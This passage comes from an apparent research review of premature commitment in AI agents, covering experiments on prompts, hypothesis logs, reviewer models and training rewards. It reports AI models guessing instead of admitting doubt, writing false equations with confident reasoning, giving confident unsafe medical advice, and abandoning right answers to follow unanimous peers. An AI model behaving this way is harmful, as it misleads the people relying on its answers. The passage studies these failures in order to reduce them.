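| GPT-4o mini | 84.4% | 50.4% | 66.5% |
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 59.1% | 76.6% |

Repeating the information recovered only part of the loss. The final message contained everything the model needed, so something earlier in the conversation was still lowering performance. The model's own premature answers are a plausible cause, but the conversation's extra length could also have contributed.

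Models also seem to build on their early attempts. Correct programs written over several messages were 27% longer on average than those written from a complete instruction. Laban and Hayashi suggest that the models failed to discard assumptions from earlier versions.

Their evidence on timing is less convincing. On the programming and arithmetic tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 points out of 100 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. The researchers did not control when the models answered, so the difficulty of the problem might have affected the timing. The conversation also ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer, so if the researchers measured timing against the actual length of the conversation, a correct first attempt would always count as late. Waiting also didn't help every model. DeepSeek-R1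 averaged 66.4 when it first answered in the fourth fifth and 50.2 in the last.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* instead attributes the problem to helpfulness training, which encourages models to guess what a typical user would want. More capable models also have this problem. GPT-5.2 averaged 48.5% when it received the instructions in pieces over several messages, compared with about 91% when it received them all at once (the paper reports 92.7%, but its four task scores average 91.1%).

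The paper tests its explanation by having another model rewrite the conversation as one complete request. This raised GPT-5.2's average to 72.6%, which supports the idea that the model had misunderstood the user. But GPT-5.2 answered the rewritten request without seeing the original conversation, so the improvement could also have come from removing its earlier answers. Missing information can explain a wrong first guess, but it can't fully explain why the model keeps that guess after the user supplies the missing details.

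### When only the final answer earns a reward

Reinforcement learning often rewards a model only for a correct final answer. An immediate guess that turns out to be correct earns as much as an answer reached by reasoning, so the reward does not discourage a model from settling on an answer early and filling in the reasoning afterwards.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that grading can reward guessing over admitting doubt. If a correct answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a model with a 20% chance of being right averages 0.2 by guessing and 0 by admitting doubt, and guessing is the better strategy whenever that chance is above zero. This explains why training might discourage a model from leaving a question open at the end, but not why it would settle early, since it could reason at length and then guess.

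Gai and colleagues studied early settling with Countdown, an arithmetic game in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with a reward of 1 for a valid equation that reached the target and 0 for anything else. At some stages of training, the model stopped reasoning and wrote only an equation. For example, given 261, 278, 194 and 229 and a target of 406, it wrote 261 + 278 − 229 + 194 = 406, although the left side equals 504.

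The researchers then told one of these versions to write out its thinking. On 100 problems, it was right 59% of the time, and 55% of its responses showed premature confidence. A version that normally wrote out its reasoning was right 98% of the time, and 24% of its responses showed premature confidence. The first version's written reasoning also had far more flaws.

This shows that reasoning can disappear when a model is rewarded for its final answers, but not that such a reward generally causes this. The version that kept reasoning was more accurate, so learning to keep reasoning was an advantage. The comparison also forced one model to use an unfamiliar style, which may have lowered its accuracy.

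To explain why training can lead to either result, Gai and colleagues propose two forces:

- **Reasoning utility** is how much accuracy a model gains by building up to an answer instead of settling on it early. To estimate it, they trained one model with an extra reward for gradual confidence and another with an extra reward for early confidence, then compared their accuracy.
- **Reasoning accessibility** is how readily the model produces gradual reasoning early in training. They estimated it from the confidence trajectories of an early version of the model.

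Reinforcement learning can strengthen a way of reasoning only if the model already uses it at least occasionally. In the Countdown experiments, the model attempted each problem eight times, and training favoured the attempts that scored above the group's average. If 30% of attempts used gradual reasoning, about 94% of groups would contain at least one such attempt. If only 1% did, about 8% of groups would, and gradual reasoning could be too rare for training to reinforce even if it were useful.

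Gai and colleagues compared four versions of Countdown. Gradual reasoning had similar utility in two of them, and the model ended with less premature confidence in the one where gradual reasoning was more accessible. In the other two, accessibility was similar, and the model ended with less premature confidence in the one where gradual reasoning had higher utility. As the problems became harder, gradual reasoning became less accessible. Its utility first increased, then fell on the hardest problems because the model failed however it reasoned.

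These results fit the theory, but they come from two pairs of tasks that may differ in other ways. The measure of premature confidence also has a problem on hard tasks. The researchers forced an answer at six evenly spaced points and recorded the share of correct answers at each, c₁ to c₆. The score was

0.5c₁ + 0.3c₂ + 0.1c₃ − 0.1c₄ − 0.3c₅ − 0.5c₆

A higher score means more premature confidence. If the share of correct forced answers rises in equal steps from 0 to 1, the score is −0.70. The score is 0 both when every forced answer is correct and when every one is wrong, so a model that can't solve a problem gets the same score as one that knows the answer immediately. After ordinary training, the average score was −0.276 on an easier version of Countdown, where accuracy was 79.2%, and −0.018 on a harder one, where accuracy was 19.1%. Much of that difference may reflect failure to find the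 answer rather than settling early.

Training is probably not the only source of early confidence. Gai and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions before applying any reinforcement learning. The share of prematurely confident responses rose with model size at every threshold they tried, including among correct answers alone. This is a correlation across three models in one subject. Larger models probably know more chemistry, so they may settle earlier, though not necessarily too soon, because they can answer correctly without working through the question.

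Training experiments aimed at reducing early settling show that changing the reward changes when a model becomes confident. Rewards can therefore influence early settling, but a reward that reduces it need not be the opposite of whatever caused it. Tsui even credits reinforcement learning based on final answers with teaching models to correct themselves, because it lets them benefit from abandoning a wrong path. The two findings could both hold if the effect depends on how often a model already corrects itself successfully. A model that sometimes backtracks can learn to do it more often, while a small model facing hard arithmetic may almost never produce a successful example to learn from.

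## Can prompts, written hypotheses or a second reviewer make an agent reconsider?

People who use a commercial model can change its instructions, make it keep a record of rival explanations, or have a second model review its work, but they can't change how its developer trained it. These three methods can all change an agent's answers, and the largest gains so far have come from making an agent test rival explanations against new evidence. Asking a model to reconsider without giving it anything new often achieves little and can lead it to replace right answers with wrong ones.

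### Instructions

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt, but general advice has worked poorly. The critical-thinking prompt that He and colleagues tried did not reliably reduce entrenchment, and Mehta and Datta's instruction to commit to a strategy made runs steadier but not more accurate. A more specific instruction tells the model when to withhold an answer.

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested a safety prompt on five commercial and open-weight models. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set based on United States medical licensing exams, and removed the correct option from half of them. The ordinary prompt already allowed models to abstain. The safety prompt added that a model must abstain unless it was highly confident that one option was clearly correct, and that withholding judgement was always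 safer than guessing.

The researchers also used 191 questions that physicians wrote to provoke overconfident or unsafe advice. The table shows how often each model chose an option when none was correct, and how often it gave confident advice on the physicians' questions when it should have held back.

| Model | No correct option, ordinary prompt | No correct option, safety prompt | Physicians' questions, ordinary prompt | Physicians' questions, safety prompt |
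|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% | 74% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% | 59% | 51% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% | 90% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% | 77% | 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% | 91% | 82% |

The safety prompt helped every model, and results were similar on a second set of exam questions, from African medical schools. Grok 3 improved most on the questions without a correct option, but it also became less accurate on questions that still had one, where the other four models lost only about one percentage point. With the safety prompt, every model still gave confident advice on most of the physicians' questions. One asked for notes sending a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 accepted this plan under both prompts.

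Models were more cautious when a health question suggested a possible emergency. When nothing suggested one and the question lacked important details, they answered without asking for those details 73% to 96% of the time. When the situation might be urgent, they failed to respond with proper caution 5% to 36% of the time. GPT-5.4 assigned the labels behind these rates and was also one of the models tested, so small differences between models deserve little weight.

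Handler and colleagues call all of these errors premature closure, but the exam questions gave the models nothing else to look up and no earlier answer to defend. The safety prompt raised the confidence a model needed before answering. That could help an agent that stops searching too soon, much as the agents Zhang and Li tested were helped by having the option to call the data insufficient. It is less likely to help an agent that has explained away the contrary evidence, because that agent may already be very confident.

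### Keeping rival explanations on record

A guess is easier to question when the agent has written it down next to its competitors. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, a set of tools that an agent uses to manage its hypotheses in a permanent log. It works as follows:

1. **Propose.** The agent states a hypothesis, an observation that would test it, and its belief in the hypothesis from 0 to 1, with a reason.
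2. **Test.** The agent runs an experiment or calculation.
3. **Attach the evidence.** The agent records whether the result supports the hypothesis, refutes it or is inconclusive, and states its new belief. If the result comes from a calculation or analysis, the belief can change only if the agent certifies that the result is sound.
4. **Judge.** The agent can mark a hypothesis as supported only if its belief is at least 0.8, and as refuted only if it is at most 0.2. It shelves a hypothesis that it can't test further and gives the reason.
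5. **Develop.** The agent can refine a hypothesis or merge several into one, but only if it has already attached evidence to them or judged them.

The water company's agent would record a belief of 0.7 in the pipe works and 0.3 in the treatment plant. After it opened the map, its belief in the pipe works should fall to 0.37, which is too low for "supported" and too high for "refuted", so the question would stay open. However, the protocol takes these numbers from the model instead of calculating them, so the agent could still record the map as inconclusive and leave the pipe works at 0.7. The log would not prevent that mistake, but a person reading it could find the entry where it happened.

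Takahara and Mizoguchi tried the protocol with GPT-5.5 on three questions about which crystal structures a simulation favours and why. For one of the questions, they also ran an agent that had the same model and research tools but planned its work without the protocol. They ran each agent three times. Of the planning agent's classified steps, 83% were tests and none were belief updates. With the protocol, a belief update immediately followed 78% of the evidence steps.

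That contrast is partly due to how the researchers counted belief updates. A step counted as an update whenever an agent used the protocol's evidence tool and changed its number. The planning agent had no such tool, so its updates could be counted only from what it wrote. The researchers also did not compare the accuracy of the two agents' conclusions.

In the log, evidence overturned some of the agent's initial beliefs. Its belief in one textbook explanation fell from 0.50 to 0.14, and its belief in an idea it had doubted rose from 0.45 to 0.83. But no hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended below 0.5, and the agent eventually marked every one of them as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi offer two explanations: the agent gave high starting beliefs only to hypotheses that deserved them, or it did not test the hypotheses it favoured severely enough, which would be premature commitment despite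 the written record. The threshold for support offers little protection here, because hypotheses made by merging others started at 0.81 on average, already high enough to count as supported.

The protocol's results also depend on the model using it. On the same question, GPT-5.5 proposed an average of 14.7 hypotheses per run, GPT-5.4-mini 6.7 and GPT-4.1 4.0. GPT-5.5 resolved all of its hypotheses, while GPT-5.4-mini left 36% unresolved. In one of its three runs, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations, but never attached a result to any of the hypotheses.

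### Choosing the test that separates the rivals

Listing hypotheses helps little if the agent then runs tests that all of them would pass. *EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by turning each hypothesis into a structural causal model, which specifies what affects what and gives equations for the effects. The agent can then use the equations to derive what each hypothesis predicts, which models struggled to do in the experiments by Gogleva and colleagues.

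EvoSCM normally keeps six rival models. In each round, the agent looks for an experiment on which their predictions differ most and writes down every prediction before running it. It then compares the predictions with the result and describes in words what each model got wrong. To fix the problem, it makes the smallest change that would work, such as a new value in an equation or, if necessary, a new cause. It checks each revised model against all the earlier results and discards any that no longer fit.

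In the water example, the map is a test of this kind. If the pipe works are to blame, most complaints should come from the north. If the plant is to blame, they should come from every district it supplies. An agent that has written down both predictions can still claim that southern residents only noticed the colour because of the news, but that claim will visibly contradict its written prediction.

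Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 22 simulated physical worlds with unfamiliar laws, which an agent had to discover by experiment. The agent's score for explaining the laws rose from 39.8% to 65.3% with GPT-5.4 and from 51.6% to 75.1% with GPT-5.5, and both models needed fewer experiments. On 45 simulated gene networks, the share the agent reconstructed exactly rose from 18.5% to 77.0% with GPT-5.6 Luna and from 28.2% to 70.4% with the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

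Removing parts of the method shows which ones matter. These are the explanation scores for GPT-5.5 on the physical worlds:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 51.6% |
| Full method, six rival models | 75.1% |
| One model, no rivals | 63.3% |
| Hypotheses in ordinary prose | 48.2% |
| Experiments chosen at random | 47.5% |
| Models rewritten freely instead of edited | 70.7% |

Writing the hypotheses in prose gave no improvement over the ordinary agent, so the benefit did not come from merely listing alternatives. About half of the gain remained with a single model, which suggests that exact predictions help even when there are no other models to compare. Random experiments are a weak comparison because an ordinary agent would not choose its tests that way, so their low score probably exaggerates how much the agent gained by looking for disagreement between models.

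Some of the method's value also depends on which model builds the causal models. On the physical worlds, Qwen3.6 scored 30.7% alone, 48.9% with causal models it had developed itself and 74.0% with ones from GPT-5.6 Sol, so it was far better at applying a good causal model than at developing one.

All of these tests took place in simulations, where an agent can repeat experiments and change variables at will. An agent investigating tap water can seldom do either. The scores also measure discovery rather than willingness to abandon a favoured hypothesis. In the one case the researchers trace in detail, the agent started with a force law that was too simple and reached the right one by adding two corrections, so it never had to give up its first idea.

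### A proposal to require refutation

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, propose requiring a search for contrary evidence. If an agent helps produce a scientific claim from existing data, the claim should come with the best attempt to refute it. The agent would suggest other explanations and run the checks most likely to break its own conclusion. Journals could require a runnable copy of the analysis, and reviewers could have another agent attack it. Fa and Culjak argue that researchers used to skip such checks because they took time, and that agents can run them in almost no time.

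This position paper does not test whether the requirement would work. Its one demonstration illustrates the problem, using two agents that analysed the same American health survey. One was told to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no such link. Both succeeded using defensible methods.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. The first agent found that the depression score fell by 0.045 points for every 10 units of vitamin D. The second agent's 95% confidence interval, in the same units, runs from −0.05 to +0.06, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second analysis was too imprecise to detect the effect, so it doesn't rule the effect out.

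The demonstration also exposes a weakness in the proposal. An agent found nothing when told to find nothing, so an agent told to refute a claim may produce a refutation even if the claim is true. Someone would still have to judge whether the refutation was sound.

### A reviewer who starts afresh

Another approach is to have a model check the finished answer. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) describes early work from 2023. Huang and colleagues reported that models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying could make their answers worse. Liang and colleagues used the term "degeneration of thought" for loops in which a model keeps confirming its own position, and proposed debate between models to break these loops.

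Later studies of debate have had mixed results. He et al. detected no entrenchment when two copies of a model debated, but a debate can avoid entrenchment without reaching the right answer. A 2025 evaluation of five debate methods on nine benchmarks (cited in Song, 2026, *More Rounds, More Noise*) found that the methods did not reliably beat a single agent, and that only combining different models helped consistently.

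A newer approach withholds the first agent's reasoning from the reviewer, so that the reviewer has no earlier argument to continue. *AutoResearch* (2026) describes an automated research system whose critic receives the hypothesis, the plan, the results and the criteria for success, but none of the reasoning that produced them.

Song tested the idea with 30 programs, technical documents and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Each contained five planted errors, and Opus 4.6 reviewed each one under four conditions. The table gives the F1 scores, which both missed errors and false alarms lower.

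| What the reviewer had | F1 |
|---|---|
| The finished work only, in a new session | 28.6% |
| The whole history, reviewing for the first time | 27.1% |
| The finished work and the original instructions, in a new session | 23.8% |
| The whole history and its first review, reviewing again | 21.7% |

The fresh reviewer clearly did better than a second review in the original session (p = 0.004), but its small lead over a first review there could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). The paper's first version also claimed the lead over a first review, but Song withdrew that claim after finding that the records of one run could not be verified. The test may understate the value of a fresh start, because it used planted errors rather than conclusions that the model had reached and argued for.

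In Song's follow-up with the same material, a second round of review added more false alarms than correct findings. A single fresh review found an average of 2.64 of the five errors and raised 5.23 false alarms. When the reviewer could question the author and then review again, it found 3.03 errors and raised 8.47 false alarms. Song suggests that a reviewer required to find something new starts inventing problems after finding the obvious ones. An agent that acted on every comment would damage a good deal of sound work.

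A different model may be a better reviewer than the same model in a new session. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. A reviewer then accepted or rejected each solution, and Gemini could revise each rejected solution once.

| Reviewer | Solutions rejected | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Final score |
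|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite itself | 59 | 9 | 3 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28 | 12 | 0 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 52 |

Gemini rejected 18 of its own 52 right answers. This did little harm only because it gave the same answer again in 15 of those cases, despite the criticism. In the other three, it switched to a wrong answer. If it had done so in all 18, its score would have fallen to 43.

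The gain with gpt-oss-20b was statistically significant, but the gain with self-review was not, and neither was the difference between the two. With only one reviewer of each kind, the experiment can't show whether gpt-oss-20b did well because it came from another developer or because it was better at mathematics. Each reviewer also saw the last 2,000 characters of the solution, so the reviews were not blind.

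A panel of reviewers provides fewer independent judgments than it has members. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that nine judges from seven model families amounted to about two independent votes, because the judges tended to make the same errors.

### When revision does more harm than good

The main objection to all of these remedies is that an agent that revises more often will also abandon more right answers. Suppose an agent gets 80 of 100 answers right, and a review then fixes 30% of the wrong answers and spoils 10% of the right ones. The review fixes 6 answers and spoils 8, which leaves 78 right. Although the review was three times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, it lowered the total because there were four times as many right answers to spoil.

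In general, let a be the share of answers that are right at first, f the share of wrong answers that the review fixes and s the share of right answers that it spoils. The review helps only if

f / s > a / (1 − a)

A review that helps a weak agent may harm a strong one, because the strong agent has fewer wrong answers to fix. If an agent is right half the time, a review improves its accuracy when it corrects a larger share of the wrong answers than it spoils of the right ones. If the agent is right 80% of the time, the share corrected must be more than four times the share spoiled, and at 95% it must be more than 19 times.

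In Tanveer's counts, self-review fixed 9 of 48 wrong answers (19%) and changed 3 of 52 right answers to wrong ones (6%). At those rates, self-review would stop helping once the agent was right about 76% of the time before review. The 6% rate is based on only three answers, so the true threshold could be quite different.

Seeing other agents' answers can make a model abandon a right answer. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, tested four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered, saw the answers of six simulated peers without their reasons, and answered again. The models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers when all six peers gave the same wrong answer, and corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers when all six were right.

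Qu and colleagues compare these figures with a condition in which the peers disagreed with each other. In that condition, the models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers and corrected 32.7% of their wrong ones. When the peers all gave the same wrong answer, the share of right answers abandoned was 47 percentage points higher. When they all gave the right answer, the share of wrong answers corrected was only 19 points higher.

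That comparison exaggerates the difference. In the mixed condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the right answer already had the most support. The questions that a model first gets wrong are also likely to be harder. The models varied greatly, too. Qwen2.5-7B followed unanimous peers almost every time, whether they were right or wrong, while Gemma-2-9B abandoned 18.4% of its right answers and corrected only 5.0% of its wrong ones. Even if the two rates were equal, an agent that is usually right would lose more right answers than it gained.

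The researchers then told the models, as a final step, to reconsider their answer in light of the whole conversation and revise it if necessary. This reduced harmful revision from 63.9% to 41.2% when all the peers gave the same wrong answer, and helpful revision from 52.7% to 33.4% when they all gave the right one. Both rates fell by a little over a third, largely because the models tended to return to their first answer, so an instruction to reconsider can strengthen an early commitment.

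### Keeping only the good revisions

In July 2026, Hu argued in *One Axis, No Brake* that a filter that lets good revisions through and blocks bad ones is harder to build than it seems. A revision does harm only if the first answer was right, so the filter has to judge whether it was, and a system that could do that reliably would hardly need the review.

How well a filter can block harmful revisions without blocking helpful ones depends on how well a model's confidence, token probabilities or hidden states predict whether its answer was right. Hu measured this in six families of open-weight models. The best signals had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. One filter blocked about 95% of harmful revisions, but it also blocked most of the helpful ones. Shifting the models' hidden states in a direction associated with correct answers changed how often they revised, but within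 the normal range, helpful and harmful revisions increased or decreased together.

The argument is sound, but an imperfect filter can still improve accuracy. In the example with 80 right answers, the review fixed 6 and spoiled 8. Suppose a filter blocks 70% of the harmful revisions and 30% of the helpful ones. Under common statistical assumptions, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.77, well within Hu's range. With this filter, the review would fix 4.2 answers and spoil 2.4, a net gain of 1.8 instead of a net loss of 2. Hu acknowledges that whether a filter improves accuracy depends on the number of helpful and harmful revisions.

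The limit also applies only to signals that the system already has. In the experiments by Hu and by Qu and colleagues, the peers supplied answers without evidence or arguments, so the model learned nothing new about the question. A calculation, a retrieved document or a test of the program adds information that the first answer did not take into account. A reviewer who reads only the water agent's report will find three accurate citations and no reason to object, but one who can open the treatment plant's log can find the change of chemical, however confident the first agent sounded.

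Hu also tried having a model state in advance what would justify changing its answer, much as EvoSCM records predictions before an experiment. In a preliminary test with Qwen2.5-7B, about 37% of 76 harmful revisions broke the condition the model had set. Stating the condition did not reduce the number of revisions, but a reviewer could use it to check them.

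## Can training teach a model to keep its answer open?

Rewarding only correct final answers does little to discourage a model from settling on an answer early, so several research groups have added rewards for gathering evidence or for becoming confident later. In small models, these rewards have raised accuracy, and one of them roughly halved the share of answers that agents gave too early. There is less evidence that they teach a model to abandon an answer it has already settled on.

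### Progressive confidence shaping

Gai and colleagues built their method, progressive confidence shaping, on group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several responses to the same question and compares each one's reward with the group's average. It then makes the better responses more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The method adds a step to this comparison:

1. GRPO gives each response an advantage, which is positive if its reward was above the group's average and negative if it was below.
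2. A program calculates the same premature-confidence score as in the comparison of Countdown tasks, a weighted sum of how often the forced answers are correct at six points. In the mathematics and science experiments, it uses the probability the model gives to the correct answer instead.
3. The program multiplies the score by a constant, η (eta), and subtracts the result from the advantage.

Here are two responses that both end in the correct answer:

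| Reasoning kept | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.5 | |
| Flat trajectory | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | −0.08 |
| Rising trajectory | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | −0.68 |

Subtracting a negative score increases the advantage. With η at 0.5, the flat response gains 0.04 and the rising one gains 0.34, so training reinforces the rising one more.

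A sudden jump in confidence can score better than a gradual rise, despite what the method's name suggests. A jump from 0 to 1 between the third and fourth points scores −0.90, which is lower, and therefore better, than the score for the rising trajectory in the table. The weights mainly favour confidence that arrives around the middle of the response instead of at the start.

The method also rewards partial progress, because the program compares forced answers with the correct answer. For example, a response that ends in a wrong answer scores −0.20, and so earns a small bonus, if half of its forced answers at 60% and 80% were correct and all the others were wrong. A response that settles on a wrong answer immediately and never leaves it scores 0. It loses the ordinary reward because its answer is wrong, but it gets no extra penalty for settling early, even though this error matters most for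 premature commitment.

### Results of the shaping

| Model | Test | Ordinary GRPO | With shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Countdown, easier | 79.2% | 81.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Countdown, harder | 19.1% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | ScienceQA | 68.5% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | ScienceQA | 73.9% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | ScienceQA | 71.7% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hard mathematics problems (DAPO) | 32.2% | 35.1% |
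| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | AIME 2025, best of 64 attempts | 36.7% | 43.3% |

The gain on the harder Countdown problems is by far the largest. To find out how much of it came from rewarding partial progress, Gai and colleagues applied the shaping only to responses with correct final answers. Accuracy still rose by 24 percentage points, more than half of the original 42-point gain. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because the paper reports ordinary GRPO's accuracy as 19.1% in its results but about 30% in its training details.

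The shaping also reduced the share of correct responses to the harder Countdown problems that contained flawed reasoning, from 23.5% to 9.2%.

Gains elsewhere were modest, ranging from 2.9 to 5.8 points on ScienceQA. According to the paper's appendix, the ScienceQA questions came from another collection, SciKnowEval. Gai and colleagues suggest that larger models benefit more, but the 4-billion-parameter model gained the least, and the 8-billion-parameter model started from a lower score than the 4-billion one.

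The AIME figure is Pass@64, the share of problems for which at least one of 64 attempts is correct. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the number solved rose from 11 to 13, which could easily be chance. On HMMT, another competition with 30 problems, the number rose from three to five, but the researchers had used HMMT results to choose which version of the model to test. The DAPO test had 500 problems, so it is stronger evidence of a small gain in mathematics.

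Gai and colleagues also gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B problems with misleading hints, such as a wrong answer attributed to an authority. The share of responses that acknowledged the hint rose from 15.2% to 22.2% on AIME problems and from 5.4% to 8.2% on GSM-Hard. They interpret this as more faithful reasoning. But a program counted acknowledgements by searching for words such as "professor", whether or not the model followed the hint, so the result doesn't show that the hints misled the model less often.

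### Cutting off runs that have gone astray

Progressive confidence shaping works on a single piece of reasoning, without tools. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, trained agents that had to ask for information over several turns. They measure how far an agent's picture of the task is from the truth by

Ψ = −log b

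where b is the probability the agent gives to the true answer. If b is 0.5, Ψ is 0.69, and if b is 0.05, Ψ is 3.00. Zou and colleagues assume that an agent makes larger errors in updating its beliefs when it is already far from the truth. They prove that, under this and other assumptions, an agent can reach a point after which further turns are not expected to bring it any closer. They call this a belief trap.

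Getting stuck also distorts what the agent learns. Suppose an agent asks five useful questions, then repeats itself for fifteen turns and fails. Training that rewards only the final result can penalize the useful questions for the failure, especially when the unproductive part is long.

Their method, T3, ends a training run when it detects a likely trap. The program can't observe Ψ directly, so it looks for a different warning sign in each task:

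| Task | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Guess a hidden number from feedback about its digits | A guess that earlier feedback has ruled out |
| Identify hidden logic circuits | Three turns in a row that eliminate no candidates |
| Explain a strange story by asking yes-or-no questions | Five replies of "unknown" in a row |
| Estimate a user's film preferences | An estimate that moves further from the truth twice in a row |

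For instance, if an agent finds out that a number contains no 1 and then guesses 1567, the program stops the run, and the agent is trained only on the steps up to that point. A fifth task, recommending films, uses the same warning sign as the preference task.

Zou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three reinforcement learning algorithms, adding T3 to each. T3 improved 17 of 18 results and lowered the other by 0.1 points. It raised accuracy in number guessing from 61.3% to 91.4% with GRPO, and accuracy on the circuits from 61.7% to 77.8% with PPO.

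The largest gain was in film recommendation, where the score rose from 14.7% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 55.7% with this training, using an algorithm called GSPO. The model had scored 27.7% before any training, so part of the gain came from avoiding the harm done by ordinary reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 83.3% without this training.

Shorter runs explain some of T3's benefit. When the program stopped circuit runs at random, with a 10% chance at each step, accuracy rose to 69.0%, a gain nearly half as large as T3's. With a 50% chance, accuracy fell to 13.2%, probably because many runs ended before the agent had learned anything. The 3-billion-parameter version of the model improved only slightly with T3, while the 7- and 14-billion versions improved more.

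These results don't show that the agents became better at revising their beliefs. T3 ends a run at the point where the agent most needs to change its mind, so the agent never earns a reward for escaping a trap and may learn only to avoid traps.

### Rewarding progress towards the truth

Instead of discarding unproductive turns, training can reward the productive ones. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to play 20 Questions, in which a player identifies a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions. After each reply, they measured the probability that the model gave to the secret word, and rewarded the change in its logarithm:

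log bₜ − log bₜ₋₁

This is the amount by which Ψ falls in one turn. If the probability rises from 0.01 to 0.04, the reward is log 4, or about 1.39, before scaling. If the probability then falls to 0.02 on the next turn, the reward is 0 instead of −0.69, because Auzina and colleagues did not want to punish temporary losses of confidence.

Ignoring falls in probability gives the agent room to reconsider, but it also lets the agent earn reward without making net progress. If falls counted, gains and losses would cancel, and the total reward would depend only on the first and last probabilities. Because they don't count, an agent whose belief keeps rising from 0.02 to 0.04 and falling back earns log 2 on every rise. The training limits this by penalizing repeated questions and extra turns.

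The 4-billion-parameter model found the word in 33.7% of games, compared with 24.4% after ordinary GRPO and 13.3% before reinforcement learning. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 24.8%, 16.5% and 10.0%. DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model without this training, scored 14.4%. The agents learned to ask better questions, but the experiment did not test whether they abandoned a favoured word more readily when a reply ruled it out.

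### Rewarding what the evidence supports

A reward based on the true answer can still favour a lucky guess. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead bases the reward on the evidence the agent has gathered, which matches the definition of premature commitment more closely.

In one task, an object is under one of four cups. The agent lifts cups 1 and 3 and finds nothing, so the object is equally likely to be under cup 2 or cup 4. Lifting another cup now earns a reward of 0, while naming cup 4 earns −7.42, even if the object is there. The program can calculate these rewards because it simulates the task and tracks exactly which answers are still consistent with the evidence.

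Sin and colleagues trained three models that read images, Qwen3-VL-4B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-4B, on hidden-object and navigation games. They tested them on new versions of those games, on visual puzzles and on simulated kitchen tasks. In the games and puzzles, an answer counted as premature if no option was at least 95% probable given the evidence. In the kitchen tasks, an answer counted as premature if the agent had not yet seen everything the task required.

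Premature answers fell from 76–87% of all answers, depending on the model, to 44–46%. Accuracy rose by an average of 17.1 percentage points, whereas GRPO that rewarded only correct answers lowered it by 1.0 point. Some of the largest gains came in the kitchen, where the agents had not trained. Qwen3-VL-4B improved there from 28.4% to 61.2%.

After the training, between 84% and 90% of answers on the visual puzzles were still premature. The training also made the opposite error more common in the two Qwen3-VL models, which finished about 9% of their runs without an answer, up from about 1%.

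Training taught the agents to keep looking while they were unsure. Before each action, the agents had to list the answers they still considered possible. When the evidence was insufficient and the list contained several answers, untrained models still committed to one on 3% to 68% of turns, depending on the model and test. Trained models did so on 0.1% to 2.2%.

The trained models had not consistently learned to read the evidence better. Their lists were more accurate than the untrained models' lists in some tests and less accurate in others. After training, the share of runs in which Qwen3-VL-8B had sufficient evidence but still answered wrongly rose from 2.6% to 14.6%, partly because it gathered sufficient evidence much more often. When this happened in the tabletop tasks, which include the cups, the agent had usually ruled out the true answer in its list. The training therefore helps an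 agent that stops searching too soon, but not one that misreads or explains away what it finds.

Rewarding the written list alone did not help. Qwen3-VL-4B was only as accurate on the games as an untrained model that wrote the list, and its accuracy in the kitchen fell from 34.0% to 19.7%. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) instead trains one model to write beliefs and another to act on them. The first model earns full credit for a correct claim with a suitable level of certainty and half credit for a correct claim with the wrong level. Sin and colleagues object that this scoring checks beliefs against the true state of the task, so a belief can earn credit before the evidence supports it.

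### Practice at noticing surprises

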